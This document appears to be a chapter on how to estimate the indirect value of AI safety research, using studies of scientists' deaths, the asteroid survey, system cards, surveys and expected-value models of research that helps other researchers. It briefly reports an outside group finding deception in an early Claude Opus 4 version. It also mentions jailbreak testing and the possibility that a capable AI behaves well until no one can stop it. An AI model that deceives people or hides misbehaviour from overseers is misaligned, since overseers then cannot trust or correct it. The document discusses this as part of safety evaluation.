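In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with collaborators of similar scientists who lived. After a scientist died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. The fall was larger for collaborators who worked on closely related topics, and depended less on whether they had worked in the same place. This suggests that they had lost a source of ideas more than the convenience of a nearby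 colleague.

Tracing could have shown that the collaborators used the dead scientist's ideas, but only a comparison could show how much worse they did after the death, with whatever replacements they found. The study can't separate the eminent scientists' help from the advantages of knowing someone famous, such as easier access to money and journals. It also leaves out newcomers who may enter a field after its leader dies, so the loss to the field could be smaller than the loss to the collaborators.

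Alexander Oettl came closer to measuring help itself. In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), he rated immunologists' productivity by their own publications and their helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked them in the acknowledgements of papers. He then looked at the co-authors of 149 scientists who had died. After a helpful scientist died, co-authors published about as many papers as before, but the quality of the papers fell. Oettl found no effect on co-authors' output after the death of a productive but unhelpful scientist. The deaths of scientists who had given criticism and advice had a larger effect than the deaths of those who had supplied materials, tools or technical work.

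This is the closest test so far of the value researchers add through other people's work, because the helpers' own papers would not have revealed it. A committee that ranked the immunologists by publications would have overlooked some whose absence did the most damage. The result doesn't easily carry over to enabling research in AI safety, which often consists of tools and datasets, because those forms of help mattered less in Oettl's data than a colleague's comments on a draft. But anybody can download a benchmark, whereas a materials request in immunology might help only one laboratory. Oettl also measured the effect on co-authors, who know the helper personally, and not on strangers who use the helper's work.

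Research funding can also vary by accident. At the NIH, committees organized by scientific field score grant applications, but institutes devoted to particular diseases pay for them. The NIH converts each committee's scores into ranks, so an application's rank depends partly on which other applications the same committee reviewed. Some areas of research therefore receive windfalls that have little to do with their promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) uses these windfalls to estimate that an additional $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. About half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for.

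Funders tend to support areas that are already promising, and companies file patents in those areas for the same reason, so grants and patents would rise together even if the grants did nothing. Linked records can't rule this out, but the windfalls address it. An area's luck in the ranking should be unrelated to its promise, so any extra patents are probably due to the money. However, the estimate is an average over many grants and doesn't show whether a particular grant was useful.

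A funder of AI safety research could create a comparison of this kind on purpose. If it had 60 applications of nearly equal merit and money for 30, it could choose which to fund by lottery, then count three years later how often other groups had built on the work of funded and unfunded applicants. With only 60 applicants the result would be imprecise, but several funders could pool their results.

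### From a layer of clay to a catalogue of asteroids

The record of research's indirect effects on existential risk is most complete for asteroid impacts. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*. They had measured iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, in thin clay layers from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Samples from Italy, Denmark and New Zealand contained 20 to 160 times the normal amount. The team concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the Earth and caused the extinction.

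The Alvarez paper contained no plan to protect anybody, but the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, among others, has credited it with starting serious interest in the danger of future impacts. NASA sponsored a workshop on that danger in 1981. Congress later asked for a study of how to find dangerous asteroids, which NASA delivered in 1992 as *The Spaceguard Survey*. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years. By 2011, astronomers working with NASA's WISE space telescope estimated that there were about 981 of these, of which 911 had been found. More than 95% have now been found. As of 2025, astronomers had found less than half of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, which could destroy a city or a region but not civilisation.

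| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The 1980 paper made scientists take impacts seriously | The 1981 workshop and later accounts by people in the field | Documented, though partly from memory |
| Their concern led NASA to adopt a search goal | The 1992 study and the 1998 goal | The goal is documented; the paper's share in it is inferred |
| The goal led astronomers to find most large asteroids | Dated discoveries and an independent estimate of the total | Documented |
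| People would use a warning to prevent an impact | One successful test on a small asteroid | Mostly inferred |
| Humanity is less likely to suffer an existential catastrophe | None | Inferred |

The second link is uncertain because other events also encouraged the search for asteroids. An asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed close to the Earth in 1989, shortly before Congress asked for the study. In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks the size of the Earth. Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker had also been searching for near-Earth asteroids since 1973, well before the iridium paper. An evaluator can therefore document that the paper contributed, but not what fraction of the later effort depended on it.

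For the fourth link, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Dimorphos is about 160 metres wide. An asteroid one kilometre across has roughly 240 times its volume, so deflecting it would require a much stronger push or many more years of warning.

The catalogue does not itself deflect asteroids. Astronomers' calculations indicate that none of the large asteroids found so far will hit the Earth this century. If no other large one will either, the search has so far reduced uncertainty but not the number of impacts. It would have prevented a catastrophe only if an asteroid had been on course to hit. The result was still worth knowing, and nobody could have ruled out an impact before the search.

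### Adoption by AI companies

In AI safety, companies sometimes record their use of outside work in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Two examples from 2025 show what such a record can and cannot establish.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports tests of the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. For these tests OpenAI cites StrongREJECT, a benchmark published in 2024 by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. Souly's team had noticed that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced answers too vague or wrong to help anybody. They considered their main contribution to be an automatic grader that measures how useful a forbidden answer would be. According to the card, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into its own test prompts and scored the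 answers with its own graders. OpenAI therefore did adopt part of StrongREJECT, but it seems to have left out the grader. Someone who only counted the benchmarks named in system cards would miss this omission.

In the other example, Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, an outside group that tests whether models deceive people in pursuit of a goal. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found so much deception that it advised against deploying that version. Anthropic released a later version, and wrote that it had largely corrected a training problem that affected the early one. Apollo's result thus reached people who could postpone a release, which most benchmark results don't. But Anthropic's own staff were finding related problems at the same time, so the card doesn't establish that Apollo's result caused the correction.

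There are also signs that people ignore relevant work from outside their own circle. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, a popular branch of interpretability research. They say the newcomers keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in such venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

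These complaints are about whether safety researchers read other academics, which is a slightly different question from whether companies use outside safety researchers' work. They also come from people with an interest in being cited. Companies publish selectively, so some adoption probably goes unrecorded, and a method's absence from published papers is weak evidence that nobody uses it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to take on.

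The two system cards have the opposite bias. Companies like to show that they consult outsiders, and anyone who looks for examples of adoption will find them. Neither kind of evidence gives a rate. To estimate one, an evaluator could draw 50 safety methods at random from papers published in 2023 and ask engineers at each large company, in confidence, which ones they had tried, which they still used, and which they had never heard of. The last answer would be especially useful because a method that engineers tried and rejected needs a different remedy from one that never reached them.

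### Asking people what influenced them

An effect on people's choice of career or research topic may leave no record, so evaluators have to ask the people involved. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk since renamed Coefficient Giving, surveyed a little over 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on the long-term future. It asked which organisations, people and writings had influenced their paths. Respondents credited the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours among their most important influences.

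A survey like this can detect influences that leave no citation, such as a conversation at a conference or a blog post someone read as a student. It can also suggest which groups to investigate further. But the answers have several biases, most of which favour organisations that are well known within the field:

- The funder chose people who had stayed and done well. Anyone whom the same organisations had bored, misled or put off was much less likely to be in the sample.
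- People remember the name on a website better than the colleague who mentioned it. They also tend to turn a series of accidents into a story with a turning point.
- Many respondents worked in organisations that Open Philanthropy funded or might fund, so they had a reason to praise the organisations it was known to like.
- Several influences can each seem decisive to the same person. If a respondent says that a book, a friend and a fellowship were all essential, adding up the answers counts one career three times.

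The questions were also about people's careers rather than the results of their work. A researcher may sincerely credit an essay with bringing her into AI safety and then produce nothing that anyone uses.

Evaluators can reduce some of these biases by surveying everyone who applied to a training programme, including those it rejected, and by asking people about their plans before the programme starts, so that nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. They can also ask about particular decisions. "Which dataset did you use in your last project, and what was your second choice?" is easier to answer honestly than a question about what shaped a person's thinking, and the evaluator can check part of the answer against the published paper.

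### Where the record ends

None of these methods measures the effect of better safeguards on existential risk. The ideal test would be a trial that gave a safeguard to some civilisations and withheld it from others, but we can observe only one civilisation. The trial would also have to be very large. If a research programme lowered the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% per century, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require observing about 150,000 civilisations in each group for a hundred years, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

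The survival of that one civilisation is almost no evidence of the programme's effect, because a century without a catastrophe is 99% likely if the risk is 1% and 99.1% likely if the risk is 0.9%. Comparing countries, companies or laboratories is no easier, since an existential catastrophe would affect all of them.

Smaller accidents happen more often, and evaluators can count them. If a monitoring method halves the number of times that AI systems take a forbidden action in ordinary use, it has at least had a real effect. But evaluators can't tell from that count whether the method would also work against a much more capable system, because small failures may have different causes from a catastrophe, and a capable system might behave well until no one could stop it.

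For asteroids, a well-tested theory partly makes up for gaps in the historical record. Astronomers have spent centuries predicting the paths of planets, comets and, more recently, spacecraft, and checking the results. They can therefore say with confidence whether a catalogued asteroid will hit the Earth in the next few decades, although no large one has done so in recorded history. No theory predicts with comparable accuracy how an advanced AI system will behave after training. For a benchmark or a detector, the record may show who used it, what they changed and which company installed the result. Anything the evaluator then writes about extinction is a judgement, and the assessment should say so at the link where the evidence ends.

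## Estimating how much other people's solutions improve

A funder with money for only one of two good applications has to compare them even when past evidence doesn't help. One way is to estimate the probability of each step between the research and the reduction in risk, then calculate how much the research would lower the expected risk. The arithmetic is simple, but finding reliable probabilities and working out how the downstream solutions combine are harder. Depending on how the solutions combine, the same improvement can be worth more than twice as much in one case as in another.

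### A worked example

In an invented case, the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is 10% unless somebody adds new safeguards. Group A is building a safeguard that has a 30% chance of working and would cut this risk by a fifth if it works. Group B's safeguard has a 20% chance of working and would cut the risk by a tenth. Team T then publishes a test method that lets both groups see where their designs fail. With the method, A's chance rises to 40% and B's to 30%.

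Assume for now that the two safeguards succeed or fail independently, and that if both work, B's removes a tenth of whatever risk A's leaves. Their effects then multiply:

| Step | Without T's method | With T's method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk left after A, on average | 1 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.94 | 1 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.92 |
| Share of risk left after B, on average | 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98 | 1 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.97 |
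| Share left after both | 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.9212 | 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.8924 |
| Expected risk | 9.212% | 8.924% |

T's method therefore lowers the expected risk by 0.288 percentage points. About two thirds of this reduction comes through Group A. The reduction would be 0.196 points if only Group A used the method, and 0.094 points if only Group B used it.

The groups may never adopt the method. If there is a 50% chance that both adopt it and a 50% chance that neither does, the expected gain halves from 0.288 to 0.144 points. This estimate assumes that nobody else would have supplied a similar method, so it often overstates the research's contribution.

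The three decimal places come from the multiplication and don't reflect how much anyone knows. T could measure part of the improvement by giving the method to some teams and withholding it from others, but the claim that A's safeguard would cut existential risk by a fifth is pure judgement. Sensible people who have read the same papers could reach very different estimates. A pessimist who thinks the method adds only 2 points to each group's chance of success and has a 20% chance of adoption gets an expected gain of about 0.012 points. An optimist who expects 20 extra points for each group and an 80% chance of adoption gets about 0.46, roughly 40 times as much.

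The estimate is still useful for comparing projects, because some of the worst guesses cancel out. If the baseline risk is really 1%, every gain in the example shrinks to a tenth, but a project that looked twice as good as another still does, provided both address the same danger. The pessimist and the optimist disagree enough about adoption to change the answer fourfold, and enough about the size of the improvement to change it about tenfold, so an assessor with only one week should spend it investigating how much the method helps.

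### Substitutes, complements and parts that must all work

A and B might be rival detectors, and a company would install only one of them. If both worked, the company would choose A, and B would add nothing. Economists call such products substitutes.

Alternatively, A's safeguard might detect dangerous behaviour while B's shuts the system down quickly. Each is somewhat useful alone, because staff can shut the system down by hand after a warning from A's detector, or trigger B's shutdown when they suspect a problem. If the two together would halve the risk, they are complementary, because their separate reductions of a fifth and a tenth add up to less than half.

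In the most demanding case, neither has any effect without the other. In the table, this pair has the same joint effect as the independent pair, a 28% cut, to keep the comparison fair.

| Arrangement | Cut in risk if both work | Expected risk without the method | Expected risk with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 20% | 9.260% | 9.020% | 0.240 |
| Independent safeguards | 28% | 9.212% | 8.924% | 0.288 |
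| Complements | 50% | 9.080% | 8.660% | 0.420 |
| Both parts must work | 28% | 9.832% | 9.664% | 0.168 |

T's work is the same in every row. The complements gain most because they are worth most when both safeguards work, and the method doubles the chance of that from 6% to 12%. A team that publishes a tool usually can't tell which row describes its case, but the people building the safeguards often can. An assessor should therefore ask them what their safeguard would be good for if the other one failed.

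### Bottlenecks

The last row of the table has the same structure as a well-known model in economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described products that lose most of their value if anyone makes a mistake in any of several tasks. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model a worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives the worker's task on average. With n tasks, expected output is

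E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everybody performs perfectly. Only the product of the q's matters for assessing research. If a solution has several parts that must all work, its chance of working is the product of theirs.

Raising one part's chance from q to q + d multiplies the product by 1 + d/q, so adding the same number of percentage points helps more at a weak part than at a strong one. For example, a safeguard whose three parts have chances of 90%, 50% and 10% has a 4.5% chance of working. Raising the weakest part from 10% to 20% brings the total to 9%, while raising the middle part from 50% to 90% brings it only to 8.1%.

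This can reverse a funder's priorities. Suppose T has time to help only one group. If the safeguards are independent, T should help A, for a gain of 0.196 points compared with 0.094 for helping B. If both parts must work, T should help B, for a gain of 0.084 points compared with 0.056 for helping A, because B is less likely to succeed than A.

A bottleneck is worth fixing only if the other parts are reasonably good. When the other two parts each have a 90% chance of working, raising the weakest part's chance by ten points raises the chance that all three work by 8.1 points. When the other two each have a 30% chance, the same improvement adds only 0.9 points. Kremer used this property to explain why companies with skilled workers in most jobs will pay the most for a skilled worker in the remaining one. He also considered production in stages, where people can stop work on an item once somebody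 has spoiled it. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted much of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands, because a mistake there would have wasted all the earlier work. By the same reasoning, a tool that prevents failures in the last stage of building a safeguard saves more of other people's work than one that prevents the same number of failures in the first stage.

Kremer's evidence concerns wages and national incomes, such as the higher pay of secretaries at investment banks than at retail banks. It doesn't show whether a safeguard has this structure. His model also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. But safety engineers often use quantity to make up for quality. Hendrycks and Mazeika list redundancy, which means using several similar components so that no single failure is fatal, and defence in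 depth, which means stacking different defences so that one can catch what another misses. If a part has a 10% chance of working, two independent copies give a 19% chance that at least one works. Before paying to improve a weak part, a funder should check whether engineers could duplicate it or design around it instead.

### Thresholds

Some small improvements may have no effect, although the estimates so far have given all of them some value. For example, a company that refuses to install a detector because it blocks too many harmless requests may also refuse one that blocks slightly fewer.

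In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) use this problem to criticise charity evaluation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Côté and Steuwer argue that its charity evaluators practise "myopic marginalism", which means predicting what the next dollar will achieve from what earlier dollars achieved. This works for mosquito nets, because one more net does about as much good as the last, but it fails when benefits are lumpy. In their example, a farmer needs to move a lump of hardened magma that only two people together can lift. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the first would never hire anyone.

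Their historical example is footbinding in China. The custom lasted about a thousand years because a family that abandoned it alone made its daughters hard to marry. Once a large enough minority gave it up, it vanished within a generation. An evaluator who measured the benefits of campaigning shortly before that point would have found them to be zero or negative.

If nobody knows where the threshold is, any contribution might cross it, so a funder who maximises expected benefit can still value a contribution by multiplying its chance of crossing by the benefit. Suppose Group A's detector catches 80% of dangerous requests, and T's method would raise this to 85%. A company will install the detector once it meets the company's standard, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80% and 100%. Installing it would cut existential risk from 10% to 8%. The method then has a one-in-four chance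 of getting the detector installed, so its expected value is a quarter of 2 percentage points, or 0.5, although it will most likely change nothing.

Côté and Steuwer anticipate part of this. They say that knowing only that a tipping point lies somewhere between one person and everybody is "too bare a guide" for an estimate, and that history offers few similar cases to narrow that range. The Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit, could in principle handle benefits that come in jumps, but they point out that using it requires knowing what each possible group of contributors would achieve.

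They are right that the reply depends mostly on spreading the probability evenly. The method is worth 1 point if the company's standard lies between 80% and 90%, but if it lies between 90% and 100%, the method is worth nothing unless somebody else supplies the rest of the improvement. The expected-value calculation is still the right one, since a funder has to make a grant decision even if they decline to guess the standard. But the result should be reported as a range from 0 to 1 point, which a funder can narrow by asking the company what standard it would accept.

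Côté and Steuwer draw a more permissive conclusion. They consider it rational either to prefer options with known probabilities to options with unknown ones or to have no such preference, so they think a donor may reasonably choose either kind of charity. They also warn that failing to measure benefits isn't evidence that there are none if the measurement would have missed lumpy benefits anyway. This is a fair point about research too, but anyone whose project was unsuccessful could claim it was just short of a threshold. An applicant who relies on a threshold should be able to identify it, for example in a company's rules for releasing models.

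Improving a safeguard can still be valuable after it meets the standard at which a company is willing to install it. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. They argue that for existential risk each further nine remains valuable, because a single failure would be permanent. In a simple model with a constant yearly risk, each additional nine makes the average wait for a catastrophe ten times longer. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of reliability but removes nine tenths of the remaining failures.

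### Long chains and many routes

If a route has four steps and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the whole route has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of working. A project with ten separate routes may do better even if each is less likely to work. If each has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. This is the best numerical argument for research with diffuse effects, because an assessor who examined the ten routes one at a time might dismiss them all.

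Both results assume independence. This is usually too optimistic for the ten routes, because they tend to depend on a shared condition. For instance, all ten might require companies to accept a delay before releasing a model. In each row below, any single route has a 3% chance of working.

| What the ten routes share | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% |
| A condition with a 30% chance of holding, after which each route has a 10% chance | 20% |
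| A condition with a 5% chance of holding, after which each route has a 60% chance | 5% |

The average number of successful routes is 0.3 in every row, so if each success brings a separate benefit of the same size, the shared condition doesn't change the expected total. The condition matters when one success is enough and others would add little.

Treating the links in a chain as independent often makes the estimate too low. An engineer might give a 50% chance that her company would install a new scanner, but 80% if she already knew that the scanner worked and that two competitors were using it. The figure for each link should be its chance of holding given that all the earlier links have held. Four links at 50%, 70%, 80% and 80% have a combined chance of 22%, more than three times the 6% above. An assessor can also make almost any project look hopeless by splitting its route into more steps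 and giving each a moderate-sounding 50%.

T's example shows the same contrast. Suppose B's safeguard works only in cases where A's does too, perhaps because both depend on the same theory of how models hide their aims. If the two effects multiply as in the first calculation, the gain from T's method falls only slightly, from 0.288 to 0.280 points. But if both safeguards must work for either to do any good, the gain rises from 0.168 to 0.280 points, because A's safeguard no longer fails in cases where B's works.

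Engineers can test whether two finished safeguards, A and B, fail independently by running both on the same attacks. If A misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and B misses 200, about 20 should get past both if the failures are independent. If 80 do, the safeguards share a weakness, and multiplying their failure rates would understate the chance of an attack beating both by a factor of four. For routes that don't exist yet, the assessor can write down the most likely reason each would fail and see how often the same reason comes up.

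Enabling research can also create a shared weakness. If A and B both adjust their designs until they pass T's test, any flaw the test misses may remain in both safeguards. This risk grows as more groups use the test, so an assessor who counts each new user as a separate benefit should also check whether any group still tests its work another way.

### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published estimates of the cost-effectiveness of programmes that recruit and train researchers. These estimates are now more useful for showing how such a model works than for guiding current grants. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures results in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done in the present by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant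 to safety as adversarial robustness, the effort to make models harder to fool.

Other work counts for more or less than this. The model values a professor's hour at ten times a scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's at a tenth. Research on trojans counts as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The number of QARYs from one participant is

s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) c(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

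where s is the weight for the person's role and a is ability. The functions inside the integral are hours of research, relevance of the topic, productivity, the discount for later work, and the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total for its participants minus what they would have produced without it.

In the simplest worked example, $200,000 pays for ten undergraduates who start research in two years and continue for 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme moves them from a topic with no relevance to one with a relevance of 1, and there is no discounting. Each participant yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme yields 11.6, or 58 per $1 million. CAIS then added budgets, numbers of participants, career prospects and the other adjustments for four student programmes, and compared the programmes with paying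 a researcher directly.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (CAIS's own summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist studying trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
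| One PhD student studying trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

A single year of this scientist's work counts as 84 research years because the model multiplies ten times the average ability by ten times the standard relevance, then reduces the result slightly for timing and productivity. With average ability, the figure would be about 8.4, or 17 research years per $1 million, which is slightly worse than the summer course. The comparison between student programmes and direct funding therefore depends heavily on how well a funder can pick exceptional people.

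The results depend most on the relevance of the topics participants move to. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* notes that two plausible views of relevance could lead to final figures that differ by a factor of a thousand. The yearly discount also has a large effect. CAIS treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today, because it thinks early work shapes a growing field. Work done eight years from now is therefore worth about a sixth as much as work done today. Together with lower productivity and departures from AI, this discount cuts the estimate for Atlas about seventyfold and the estimate for stipends about fiftyfold. The discount usually affects the ranking less, though the student group comes first with a very high discount and joint last with a very low one. Others might reject the discount because they expect the most useful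 safety work to need more advanced models.

CAIS calls the inputs "first-pass guesses", mostly based on a short moment's thought by its staff and by people who run such programmes. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to check theirs. The model's results can be strange. CAIS also applied it to a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The event cost $5,200 and was estimated to produce 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million, about 170 times the figure for the scientist. With 300 to 400 guests, that is roughly 0.4 to 0.5 of a research year per guest. The model assumes a very slight shift in topics, which nobody had measured, and applies it to many people over long careers, counting each professor as ten scientists. An assessor who gets such a result should collect the guests' publications from before and after the event and compare them with those of similar researchers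 who did not attend.

QARYs also measure research input and don't estimate how much that research improves other people's solutions. The model counts a year spent on T's test method as a year of work with some relevance weight, and that one weight has to account for everything about groups A and B. CAIS acknowledges that its model may miss interactions between programmes, threshold effects and diffuse effects. These can make up most of the value of enabling research.

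*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives more recent evidence. Her team funds programmes that bring people into work on catastrophic risks, and it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who were doing such work or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers, and a quarter named a university group. This suggests that programmes can change careers, though the survey has the same biases as the funder's 2020 survey, and it didn't measure how much these people then reduced any risk. Asya says she has no rigorous way to compare the value of such programmes with that of direct work, and her article doesn't estimate how much one added researcher contributes.

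### Why the next researcher adds less than the average one

Her argument for these programmes starts from the claim that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a whole career on safety nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. This holds only if the friend adds about as much as the persuader. Assessors make a similar assumption whenever they estimate what a whole field achieves and divide by the number of people in it. The result is the average value of a researcher, but a funder deciding whether to pay for one more needs the marginal value.

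In a growing field, an additional researcher usually contributes less than the average one. People tend to take the most promising projects first, so newcomers get less promising ones or duplicate work already begun. They also take up experienced supervisors' time. Suppose 1,000 researchers have together lowered existential risk by 2 percentage points, and each doubling of the field, starting from the first researcher, contributed equally. The average researcher has then contributed 0.002 percentage points, and the next one would add about 0.0003, roughly a seventh as much.

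The same thing happens with tools. After groups A and B have used T's first method, T publishes a second. It raises each group's chance of success by only another 2 points, because the first method had already exposed the most obvious faults. If both groups adopt both methods, the first lowers the expected risk by 0.288 points and the second by 0.057, an average of about 0.17. A funder who used that average to estimate the effect of a third method would probably get a figure at least three times too high.

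Marginal value can also be higher than the average. The second worker in the farmer's field moves the lump that the first couldn't, and a research area with many junior researchers and hardly any supervisors may gain more from one supervisor than from ten more juniors. A funder can look for such cases by asking each laboratory which project it would drop if its budget fell by 5%, and what it would start if its budget rose by 5%. Unless the laboratory is short of one particular thing, both will usually be less valuable than the projects in its annual report.

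## Asking what would have happened without the work

In the worked example, Team T's test method lowers the expected risk by 0.144 percentage points, after allowing for the chance that groups A and B ignore it. That figure assumes nobody else would have supplied a similar method. If another team would have published such a method two years later, much of the benefit would have arrived without T.

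Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have produced the same result anyway, and how soon. An assessor has to estimate this, and also what T and the downstream researchers would have done with their time instead. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to a book by Bostrom, describes replaceability as a rearrangement of who works on what and when. If one person solves a problem early, whoever would have solved it later moves to a different problem, which a third person might otherwise have solved. Nobody can follow that chain very far, but the first step or two can change an estimate severalfold.

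### The value of having a result earlier

The last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important and didn't. The mathematician Olle Häggström reprints most of the argument behind the joke in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) and largely agrees with it.

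Bostrom treats a discovery as an act that moves the arrival of information to an earlier date. The discovery is then worth only as much as having the information sooner, however valuable the information itself may be. Someone who solves a problem that others would soon have solved may show great skill and still hardly benefit the world. Bostrom allows that even a slightly earlier solution is sometimes immensely valuable, and thinks this is more plausible when people put it to use at once. If they only use it to build more theory, having it slightly earlier matters only when the further theory is itself important and urgent. He also compares the value of having the solution earlier with what the same person could have achieved on another problem. He concludes that some of the best minds should leave the eternal questions to more competent successors and work on problems for which the date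 of the answer matters.

The argument depends on knowing roughly when people will need a result. A commenter on Häggström's post noted that Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. He said the theorem could have come fifty years later without harm, but not two hundred, and nobody at the time could have known which delay was acceptable. Häggström replied that people have to set research priorities under uncertainty anyway. That reply is fair for a benchmark, because its written route specifies who will use it and roughly when, but weaker for a new concept with a diffuse effect, because nobody can say by when people will need it.

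Bostrom's first step also assumes that the information would have arrived later anyway. If only one group would ever have pursued the result, it might otherwise never have arrived, or not in time. Having the result earlier is then worth as much as the result itself, so the definition still works but doesn't lower the estimate. The famous unsolved problems in the joke are the least likely to depend on one group, because many capable people are trying to solve them.

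A short lead can also matter for years if it decides which approach a field adopts. Suppose T publishes a demanding test for deception, and another team would have published a shallower one six months later. Researchers write software around whichever test comes first and compare their results on it, so they keep it for eight years. T's six-month lead therefore gives the field eight years with a better test. A lead can also do harm in this way. If T had rushed out the shallow test to be first, the field would have had a test six months sooner but been worse off for most of a decade. An assessor who suspects such an effect should find out how much work switching would be for a typical user.

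The First World War provides some evidence that research can settle into different paths. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of scientists cut off by the war from colleagues on the other side. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers on the two sides became less alike each year, and they didn't fully converge once journals circulated again. But scientists from the two sides still rarely met at conferences after the war, so continued separation may explain the remaining difference just as well as a lasting effect of early choices.

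### Steady benefits and deadlines

When research has a steady benefit, its value grows with how much sooner it arrives. A monitoring tool that prevents ten accidents a year will prevent twenty more if it arrives two years sooner. Other research has to be ready by a deadline, and arriving sooner matters only if the deadline would otherwise have been missed. For example, A's and B's safeguards may have to work on the day a company first switches on a dangerous system. If T publishes a method now that another team would have published in two years, T makes a difference only if that day comes within those two years. If it comes in year 7, both groups will have had the method either way.

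If the critical date is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years, it has a 20% chance of falling in the first two, so the expected gain from T's work drops from 0.144 points to 0.0288.

Groups A and B also need time to use the method, but only a very long delay changes the gain. If they need a year, their safeguards improve in year 1 instead of year 3, which is still a gap of two years. If they needed nine years, half of the gap would come after the ten-year period, and the gain would halve.

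If the method instead had a steady benefit, lowering the risk by 0.0144 points in each year of use, two extra years would also be worth 0.0288 points. The two kinds of benefit differ when somebody has better information about the critical date. If there is a 50% chance that the date falls in the first two years, the lead is worth 0.072 points. If the date can't come before year 5, the lead is worth nothing, while the steady benefit would still be worth 0.0288. A researcher who claims urgency should therefore say which kind of benefit the work has and, if there is a deadline, why it might come soon.

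The length of the lead is usually uncertain too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another team would follow in two years, a 30% chance that one would follow in five, and a 20% chance that nobody would within ten. The chance that T's lead covers the critical date is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 45%, and the gain is 0.0648 points. An assessor who used only the most likely lead, two years, would calculate less than half that gain.

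If T would otherwise have done a project worth 0.010 points, the net value of publishing the method falls from 0.0288 to 0.0188. But publishing also frees the team that would have built the method later. If that team's new project is worth 0.004 points more than whatever it gave up, the net value rises to 0.0228. Subtracting the value of T's alternative project is right when someone asks whether T should have done the work. A funder comparing two of T's proposals shouldn't subtract one from the other first, because the comparison already accounts for the choice between them.

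The downstream researchers' time is easier to overlook. The original estimate gave Group A a 30% chance of success without the method, and that figure should be A's chance if it spent the same hours another way. If A would have used those hours to find some of the faults itself, raising its chance to 32%, the gain when both groups adopt the method falls from 0.288 points to 0.249.

### How often people make the same discovery

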